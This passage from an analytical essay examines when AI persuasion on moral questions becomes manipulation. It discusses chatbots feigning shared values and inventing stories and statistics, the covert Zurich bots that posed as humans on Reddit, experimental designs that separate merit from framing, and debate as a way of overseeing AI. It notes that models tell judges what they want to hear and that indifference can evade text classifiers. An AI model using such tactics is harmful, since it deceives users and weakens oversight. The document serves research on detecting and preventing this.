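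Klenk's answer depends on how the model chose its argument. Some of the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade. A system like this might send the listener a good reason, but it would have sent a bad one if it had predicted that would work better. That looks like indifference, either in the software or in the people who set it up. The account may seem too broad, since it implies that a lawyer who gives a jury a sound argument is manipulating them if he would have used an unsound one just as readily. Klenk can accept this result, because he doesn't think all manipulation is wrong.

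Now suppose that most people in the listener's country have never heard of the opt-out register. The model has this information but tells her only that anyone can opt out. Everything it says is true, yet the fact it leaves out matters more to someone who cares about liberty. This fails Noggle's standard for attention, at least if the omission is deliberate. It is less clear whether it counts as manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account. She can't notice a fact that nobody mentioned, but not knowing one fact may not be the kind of vulnerability they have in mind.

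El-Sayed and colleagues' paper could support either classification. They list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion that can contribute to harm, but they also say that rational persuasion can cause harm when people lack information. In their example, someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The adviser needn't have withheld anything, but the model in the organ donation example had the missing fact and left it out. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. The listener in the organ donation example can inspect the reason she was given, but not the model's choice of what to tell her.

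An omission can be manipulative even though every argument has to leave something out. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, argue that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and the order may affect what the patient decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but he still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for his interview. A model also has to choose what to include, but it could include any fact that it predicts would change the listener's answer. Selecting only for agreement favors leaving out exactly those facts.

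### "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness"

Crabtree and colleagues published a sample conversation from their experiment on transgender rights. The participant first said that they did not recognize people who see themselves as trans but could live with them, then said that they had grown comfortable with the few they knew. The chatbot replied that compassion for people who are suffering was "a crucial virtue you hold". The participant had not mentioned compassion, but the chatbot's wording closely follows a statement in the moral foundations questionnaire that participants had filled in earlier.

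The chatbot then brought up letting transgender people use bathrooms that match their gender identity, and gave only reasons in favor. The participant said such policies should be approved "so that we can all live peacefully". The chatbot replied that, "for those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", contacting lawmakers or joining advocacy groups could make a real difference. The participant agreed to consider it. The chatbot summed up by saying that they had agreed on respect and fairness, although the participant had just given peace as the reason for the policy.

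"Those of us" puts the chatbot in a group with the participant. Nothing else in the conversation suggests that GPT-4o holds these values, and its instructions were to affirm the participant's values and build on shared ones. The same instructions could have led it to claim to share someone else's commitment to loyalty or purity. GPT-4o did argue from fairness with nearly everyone, so this was at least a stable habit, though arguing from a value isn't the same as holding it. "Those of us" may also be just a friendly turn of phrase.

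El-Sayed and colleagues call this kind of claim a similarity appeal. They hypothesize that a model can build trust faster by pretending to share a user's interests. They also think building rapport carries some inherent risk of harm because, in their view, AI systems have no mental states or bonds that the rapport could reflect. If the participant believed the chatbot's claim, they probably formed a false belief, which is enough for Noggle's account. That belief would be about the chatbot, though, and not about transgender rights.

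Klenk's account applies only to the part of the sentence in which the chatbot claims to share the user's values. Compassion and fairness may be good reasons to contact a lawmaker, but the chatbot's claim to share them adds no further reason. The chatbot could have kept the reasons and dropped the claim by writing "If you care about compassion and fairness". That wording would also fit the rule that someone who reasons from conjecture should not pretend to hold the listener's premises. Nobody has tested whether the honest wording would have been less persuasive. It might have been, since users in the *Scientific Reports* experiment were more likely to accept a recommendation when they felt the chatbot understood them.

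### Invented stories and statistics

Crabtree and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to build understanding through shared values or "personal stories (simulated)". Deep canvassers tell personal stories too, but a chatbot has no family or past to draw on. In one of the researchers' illustrative dialogues, the chatbot mentions a mother who grew closer to her transgender son by supporting him. In another, it says that research from institutions like Harvard and Johns Hopkins shows that social cohesion improves in societies with strong protections for transgender people. It names no source for either claim, so a participant had no way to tell whether the mother or the research existed.

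A model can invent a story without deceiving the listener. If it says "imagine a mother whose son tells her he is transgender", she knows the model isn't reporting a real case, and the story can help her picture a situation she has never been in. If the model presents the same story as real, it also gives her testimony that the events happened. She is right to give testimony some weight, so the invented story misleads her even if she reasons well.

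Presenting an invented story as real involves a false belief, a hidden fact and misrepresented information, so it counts as manipulation on most of these accounts. Klenk's may be an exception. Someone might invent the mother to help a listener see a real reason for compassion. Because he would care about revealing reasons, he might not be manipulating the listener, though he would still be lying. An invented statistic is harder to excuse, because statistics are used in arguments mainly as evidence.

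These distinctions make manipulation hard to measure. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest prompting or training models to recognize manipulative text. Such a classifier could flag the claim to share a participant's values, and the kind of fact-checking Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used could catch many invented statistics. Neither method would easily find the missing fact about the opt-out register, because nothing in the text would be false. Klenk's indifference is even harder to detect because it depends on what the model would have said if a worse argument had worked better. A model could therefore score well on a test of its transcripts and still choose its reasons only for their effect.

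### The secret experiment on Reddit

Unlike the participants in Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, the users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview had not signed up for a study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the forum as a place where people post an opinion and invite others to respond from different perspectives. Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million users that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running an unauthorized experiment on them for months.

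The researchers said they had created 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posted more than a thousand comments. They posed as people, including a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, a trauma counselor, and a sexual assault survivor. A separate bot scanned users' profiles for personal details to tailor the replies, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*.

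The moderators called this psychological manipulation, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. They said people don't come to the forum to debate with AI or be experimented on. They also disputed that the study was necessary, pointing out that OpenAI researchers had used data from the forum without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) also called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

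The researchers said they had ethics approval. In an email to the moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Retraction Watch reports that the university stood by its approval of the study and that the principal investigator received a warning. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the university promised to investigate the incident and review how it assesses such studies, and said the researchers had decided not to publish their results. Their figures on how many users the bots persuaded were never peer-reviewed, so they are not good evidence that the tailoring worked.

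This is close to a textbook case of hidden influence, because users couldn't easily have found out that they were arguing with a machine that had information about them. But the experiment combined tailoring, personal profiles and a false identity, which a researcher could separate. For example, a chatbot could identify itself as AI and still tailor a sound argument to someone's profile. That would still raise questions about privacy and consent.

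The false identities weaken users' agreement as evidence the most. Readers have good reason to take a comment by an assault survivor or a trauma counselor seriously, because such people often know things that others don't. But the r/changemyview comments that claimed these identities were not written by survivors or counselors, so a user could have reasoned well about what she read and still been misled.

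### What manipulation does to the evidence

Dishonest methods work for either side of a dispute. A model can invent a grateful transplant patient to support presumed consent or a grieving family to oppose it, and it can claim to share anyone's values. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that an honest argument persuades 30% of listeners if a verdict is right and 20% if it is wrong. If an invented story persuades half of those who would otherwise have refused, agreement rises to 65% for right verdicts and 60% for wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio of an endorsement falls from 1.5 to 1.08. The story adds more agreement for wrong verdicts because more listeners would have refused them.

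How much this matters depends on how well the method works. If the story won over only one refuser in twenty, the ratio would still be about 1.4. A lie can therefore seriously wrong the listener but weaken the evidence only slightly. Indifference can also do little harm if listeners are careful, because a system that sends whatever persuades must send good arguments to someone who checks them well and rejects the bad ones.

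A manipulated person may also be right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo Renzo's account, manipulation can lead people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. If a listener supports presumed consent because of a made-up story about a transplant patient, the policy may still be good. A researcher who discovers the lie should disregard her endorsement and return to his earlier estimate of how likely the policy is to be good, not conclude that it is bad.

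A lie can still suggest that a case is weak if the persuader lies only after honest arguments have failed, because the lie is then a sign that they failed. GPT-4o's instructions included simulated stories from the start, so an invented story in one of its conversations would not suggest that the case for transgender rights was weak.

Manipulation can be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Many people would think he did the right thing, although an honest method would have been better. But her staying away isn't further evidence that leaving was right, because the same tactic might have worked even if leaving had been wrong.

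Even when an adviser avoids manipulation, a listener's agreement may not be good evidence that the adviser is right. Suppose two advisers, human or machine, never say anything false, explain how they choose their reasons, and try to show each listener what matters most. One has concluded that presumed consent is right and the other that it is wrong, and each honestly leaves out considerations that seem minor. Both might persuade most of their listeners. At least one would be persuading people of a wrong verdict after misjudging which considerations were minor, and those listeners would find no false statement or hidden motive.

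## Study designs that could separate merit from framing

Researchers can test whether merit or framing explains an endorsement by varying what listeners hear, what they know about the speaker, or when they answer. These experiments can reveal more than a search of transcripts for tricks, which can't show which verdict is better supported when two honest advisers disagree. If merit explains why listeners endorse a verdict, they should still endorse it when the presentation changes and be harder to persuade of the opposite verdict. If framing explains it, their endorsement should depend on the presentation, whichever verdict the speaker defends.

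### The same argument, or someone else's

A researcher can rule out tailoring as the explanation by giving every listener the same argument. If listeners all accept presumed consent after reading the same page, whether they care most about suffering, liberty or community, the model didn't win them over by picking a different reason for each. Using one argument may not reduce persuasion much, because Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that customized messages or interactive conversations did much better than a single generic message.

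A shared argument can still succeed because of its framing. In the trolley experiment, ChatGPT didn't tailor its advice to anyone, yet people followed it whether it favored or opposed sacrificing one person to save five. The check can also make a good tailored argument look bad if it works by correcting a particular listener's mistake.

A researcher can instead give a listener an argument tailored to someone else's values. The model still tailors every argument, but a listener who cares about liberty reads the one written for a listener who cares about community. If she still accepts the verdict, the fit with her values can't be the reason. Each argument should go to some listeners whose values it fits and some whose values it doesn't. Otherwise, if the argument from community is weaker, its weakness will look like an effect of the mismatch.

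Researchers still need a generic argument as a baseline, because a mismatched argument can put people off, as in the charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues. The gap between matched and mismatched arguments also depends on how bad the mismatch is. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) simulated 100,000 responses based on its results for personality-tailored ads. In the simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people, while going from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more.

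Neither check shows whether the model could have won the same agreement for the opposite verdict. Testing that requires a second advocate who knows as much about the listener and argues the other side. Chatbots have often persuaded people in both directions, but few experiments also varied the tailoring. The Polish election experiment came close. Its chatbots argued for each candidate with and without personalization, but none used arguments tailored to someone other than the listener. The two advocates may also not be equally good, because a model may argue more effectively for the side it favors.

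### Disclosing the tailoring

A listener may stop agreeing when she learns how the model chose its reasons. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested a simple form of disclosure with political ads from Facebook. They recruited people who scored especially high or low on the personality trait openness to experience, and showed each person five ads that didn't suit their personality and ten that did. Five of the suitable ads came with a popup warning that the style seemed designed to appeal to the reader. The table shows people's ratings of how persuasive the ads were, on a five-point scale.

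| Participants | Unsuitable ads | Suitable ads | Suitable ads with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The suitable ads kept most of their advantage. The estimates suggest that the warning removed between a tenth and two-fifths of it, though the reduction was statistically significant only in the third experiment. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect, which is too strong. They treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but the whole advantage was only about 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning could remove more than half of it and still count as negligible.

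People may also rate an argument as less persuasive without being any less persuaded. In the main experiment of *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people argued with a chatbot that secretly received their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations. Before they knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. After the researchers told them, the difference was 0.33 points, but their opinions didn't move noticeably less than before. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the drop in ratings could also be due to the order of the conversations. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on opinions.

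One of these participants knew about the sensing but couldn't tell how the chatbot used the data. For moral arguments, a fuller disclosure would show the listener what the model wrote for someone with different values and which facts it left out. She could then judge whether the choice of reasons mattered.

Even then, a listener who keeps her answer may have found the argument sound, or she may have ignored the disclosure. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people took the warning as confirmation that an ad suited them. A listener who withdraws her agreement may have noticed a real omission, or she may have rejected a good argument because she dislikes being profiled.

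### Stating an objection first

These checks assume that listeners look for faults in an argument, which they may do less when talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. People discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view.

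People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it couldn't hold a real opinion or had a fixed one. Tomaino suggests that people see little point in arguing with something they don't expect to persuade, so they become more open to its position. If so, a listener may agree with a chatbot's moral verdict without raising the objections she would have raised with a friend.

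People might also agree more with an AI for other reasons. Tormala and Lu found people more receptive to opposing messages when told that the messages came from AI, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (Stanford University, 2025). In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who believed their opponent was an AI also agreed more with their opponent. But as FBK Magazine notes, the researchers couldn't tell whether this belief led people to change their minds or changing their minds led them to suspect an AI. Tomaino and Jung avoided this problem by deciding what to tell each person about the source.

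The effect doesn't appear in every study. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved in a debate were more critical of its arguments. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognized the AI. People may also defend a moral conviction against a chatbot much more vigorously than a view about when to exercise, which few feel strongly about.

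To make up for missing objections, researchers could ask each listener to write down the strongest one she can think of before giving her verdict. If she still agrees, it is less likely to be because she failed to consider the other side. Researchers could ask a comparison group to summarize the model's argument instead, to separate the effect of objecting from the effect of spending more time on the question.

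The listener should write down her objection without showing it to the model. Otherwise the model can use the objection to tailor its reply, which may put more pressure on her without being any better. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a model's advice on a business case. As they challenged it more, its replies argued more strongly for its original answer.

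Writing an objection can also distort people's judgment. Someone who thinks of only a weak objection may become too confident because she feels she has considered the other side. Someone who already opposes the verdict may become more certain of her view by defending it. Researchers would therefore need to test the exercise with arguments for both verdicts. If writing an objection reduces agreement equally for both, people have become more cautious but no better at judging between the verdicts.

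### Asking again weeks later

An endorsement right after a conversation may reflect a passing mood, the last argument the listener heard, or a wish to give the answer the researchers seem to want. Asking again weeks later removes much of the influence of these factors. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo discuss conspiracy theories with 2,190 people who believed them, using evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted. This is good evidence that a tailored conversation can do more than elicit a polite survey answer.

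But the conspiracy beliefs had lasted too. Costello and colleagues describe such beliefs as notoriously persistent, so people can believe a false claim for a long time. Moral verdicts can also last without being right. Two weeks after the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people who had talked with the rule-based chatbot still answered differently from those who had talked with the consequence-based one. Where the two principles require opposite answers, at most one of these lasting views can be right.

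A mistaken moral verdict may last especially well because no later event has to contradict it. A person who wrongly accepts presumed consent may remember her answer long after forgetting the argument for it, and may repeat it to be consistent when researchers ask again. Fading agreement isn't a sign of a bad argument either, since people also forget good reasons.

A follow-up could test whether listeners understand the reasons for their verdict, as well as whether they still hold it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real and discussed them with an AI system. The conversations reduced false beliefs but didn't give people a lasting ability to spot false news themselves. In a study of moral arguments, researchers could ask a listener to explain her reasons without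 help, and then to judge a new case, such as whether hospitals may presume consent for research on leftover tissue. If she can apply the reason correctly, she has at least understood it, but that doesn't show that the reason is a good one.

### Two verdicts and three arguments

A single experiment can combine several of these checks. Suppose researchers recruit people with different values and randomly assign each to one of six groups. Three groups read an argument for presumed consent, and three read an argument against it. On each side, one group reads a generic argument, one reads an argument matched to the reader's own values, and one reads an argument matched to someone else's. Participants then say whether they endorse the conclusion of the argument they read.

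The percentages in the next two tables are invented. Merit dominates in this one:

| Verdict defended | Generic | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt presumed consent | 68% | 72% | 65% |
| Do not adopt it | 40% | 44% | 37% |

Within each column, where the fit of the argument stays the same, the argument for presumed consent gets 28 points more endorsement than the argument against it. Within each row, where the verdict stays the same, matching adds 4 points to the generic result and mismatching subtracts 3.

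In the second table, framing dominates:

| Verdict defended | Generic | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt presumed consent | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Do not adopt it | 50% | 69% | 36% |

Here agreement with the two verdicts never differs by more than a point, but matching the argument to the listener's values adds about 20 points and mismatching it subtracts about 15. The model could have persuaded a large majority to accept either verdict by fitting its argument to the listener.

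Many persuasion experiments have only the equivalent of one cell, a tailored argument for one verdict. Researchers who ran only that cell would find 72% endorsement if merit dominated and 70% if framing did, so they could not tell which dominated.

The experiment would also need a group that read no argument. Suppose 64% of that group favored presumed consent and 36% opposed it. Then the generic arguments in the merit table added 4 points for each verdict, and the 28-point gap existed before anyone read an argument. The two sides' arguments would have been equally effective, and the table would mainly reflect what people already thought.

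Detecting small effects also requires large groups. With two groups of 100 people, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 13 points. Groups of that size are large enough to detect the 28-point gap between the verdicts, but not the 4 points that matching adds. To detect a rise from 68% to 72% four times out of five, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group.

Real results could fall between these extremes. For example, matching might raise endorsement of presumed consent from 50% to 70% but raise endorsement of its opposite only from 50% to 55%. Someone who thinks there are more good arguments for right verdicts would expect this gap if presumed consent is right. But the gap would also appear if the model had simply been trained on more arguments for presumed consent.

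No table of this kind can rule out a bias that all the listeners share. If most people distrust any change in the law, arguments against presumed consent will do better in every column, whether or not the policy is good. An experiment with free citizens of a society that accepted slavery might have produced the merit table in favor of slavery. More participants from the same society would only have made the percentages more precise. Asking the enslaved people would have helped more, but some of those affected by a moral decision, such as animals and future generations, can't take part in any experiment.

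### Two models before a judge

Each listener in this design reads only one side, but in a debate, two models defend opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a model and who chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. The judge's situation is close to that of a person whom one chatbot is trying to persuade.

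*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the stories, but the judges could not. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
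| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating several drafts and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made model judges more accurate with two debaters but less accurate with one consultant. Critics of tailoring also worry about selecting arguments to win agreement, and this result suggests that doing so is more harmful when nobody argues back.

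Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, likewise found that debate beat consultancy with model judges. They cautioned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. When a model could choose which answer to defend, debate judges followed its choice less often than consultancy judges did, so they avoided some of its mistakes but were slightly less accurate when it had chosen correctly. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many human errors in an earlier consultancy experiment arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to point that evidence out.

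Later experiments used questions on which judges had their own opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, across 448 consultancies. Debate had a clear advantage among people with mainstream views, but its advantage among sceptics could easily be due to chance.

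The detailed results for consultancy make it possible to calculate how often judges agreed with the consultant's answer.

| Consultant's answer | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 39% | 63% |

The consultant won over many people, whether the answer being argued for was correct or wrong. Before the conversations, people were about 1.6 times as likely to agree with a correct answer as with a wrong one. Afterwards, they agreed more often, but the ratio fell to 1.3, so their agreement was weaker evidence. After debates, judges chose the right answer about 2.3 times as often as the wrong one, up from 1.7 times before. Each person judged several claims, so these ratios are less certain than 896 sessions might suggest, but they show how hearing a single advocate can weaken agreement as evidence even when there is a correct answer.

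The most recent evidence is more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, including the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

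The people who saw debates started below the 50% expected from guessing. If they had become unsure and guessed again, their accuracy would have risen by about nine points. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The results fit the earlier findings in favor of debate but add only moderate support.

Using models as judges would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found them unreliable substitutes for human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. The researchers also had panels of seven model judges discuss their answers after a debate. They had prompted some judges with true background beliefs and others with false ones. When all seven were copies of one model, outvoted judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while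 those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A varied group of listeners may therefore help correct biases that only some of them have.

### From known answers to moral questions

The researchers could measure accuracy in these studies only because they knew the correct answers. On a moral question, they can record which side wins, but not whether it should have won. Debate may also have a smaller advantage on moral questions. Khan and colleagues marked quotations that matched the story word for word, so judges could trust them. A debater can similarly expose a false figure about organ donors, so debate should help with the factual parts of a moral argument, but a quotation can't settle how much weight liberty deserves against lives saved.

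Two sides that accept the same facts can each give a consistent account of why those facts matter. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, competition between such accounts leaves listeners close to their original views. The judge's verdict in a debate about presumed consent might then mostly reflect the opinion the judge already held.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) offers some sign of this. It tested debate on 145 questions without agreed answers, drawn mostly from collections of moral dilemmas. The researchers prompted four models several times for their own views and kept only questions on which their answers were stable. The models then debated each other from both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, an average of 84.5% of Haiku's judgments on each question favored the same position,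 even though the debaters and their arguments changed.

All four models won debates more often when they defended the position they had favored beforehand. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But they did not measure the views of the judge, Haiku. If Haiku tended to share the debaters' views, a model would win more often with its own position even if it argued no better for it.

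A separate comparison makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument against the debater's view as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more elaborate arguments. Yet the position with the higher-rated arguments won fewer debates. All the judges were models, so the results don't show whether people would respond the same way.

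When the researchers let the models choose a side and described a judge likely to disagree with the models' own view, the models often defended the judge's supposed view instead. They rarely abandoned their own view when they were given no description of the judge. A model that can choose its verdict may therefore win agreement by telling listeners what they already think, so the worked design assigns the verdict in advance.

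A moral debate experiment with human judges would need to record each judge's opinion beforehand and have models with opposing views each argue both sides. The debaters should speak simultaneously, because Haiku tended to favor whoever spoke second when they took turns. Suppose presumed consent won over more of its initial opponents than the opposite verdict did, regardless of which model defended it. The judges' starting opinions or one model's preference would not easily explain that result, but a bias shared by the judges still could.
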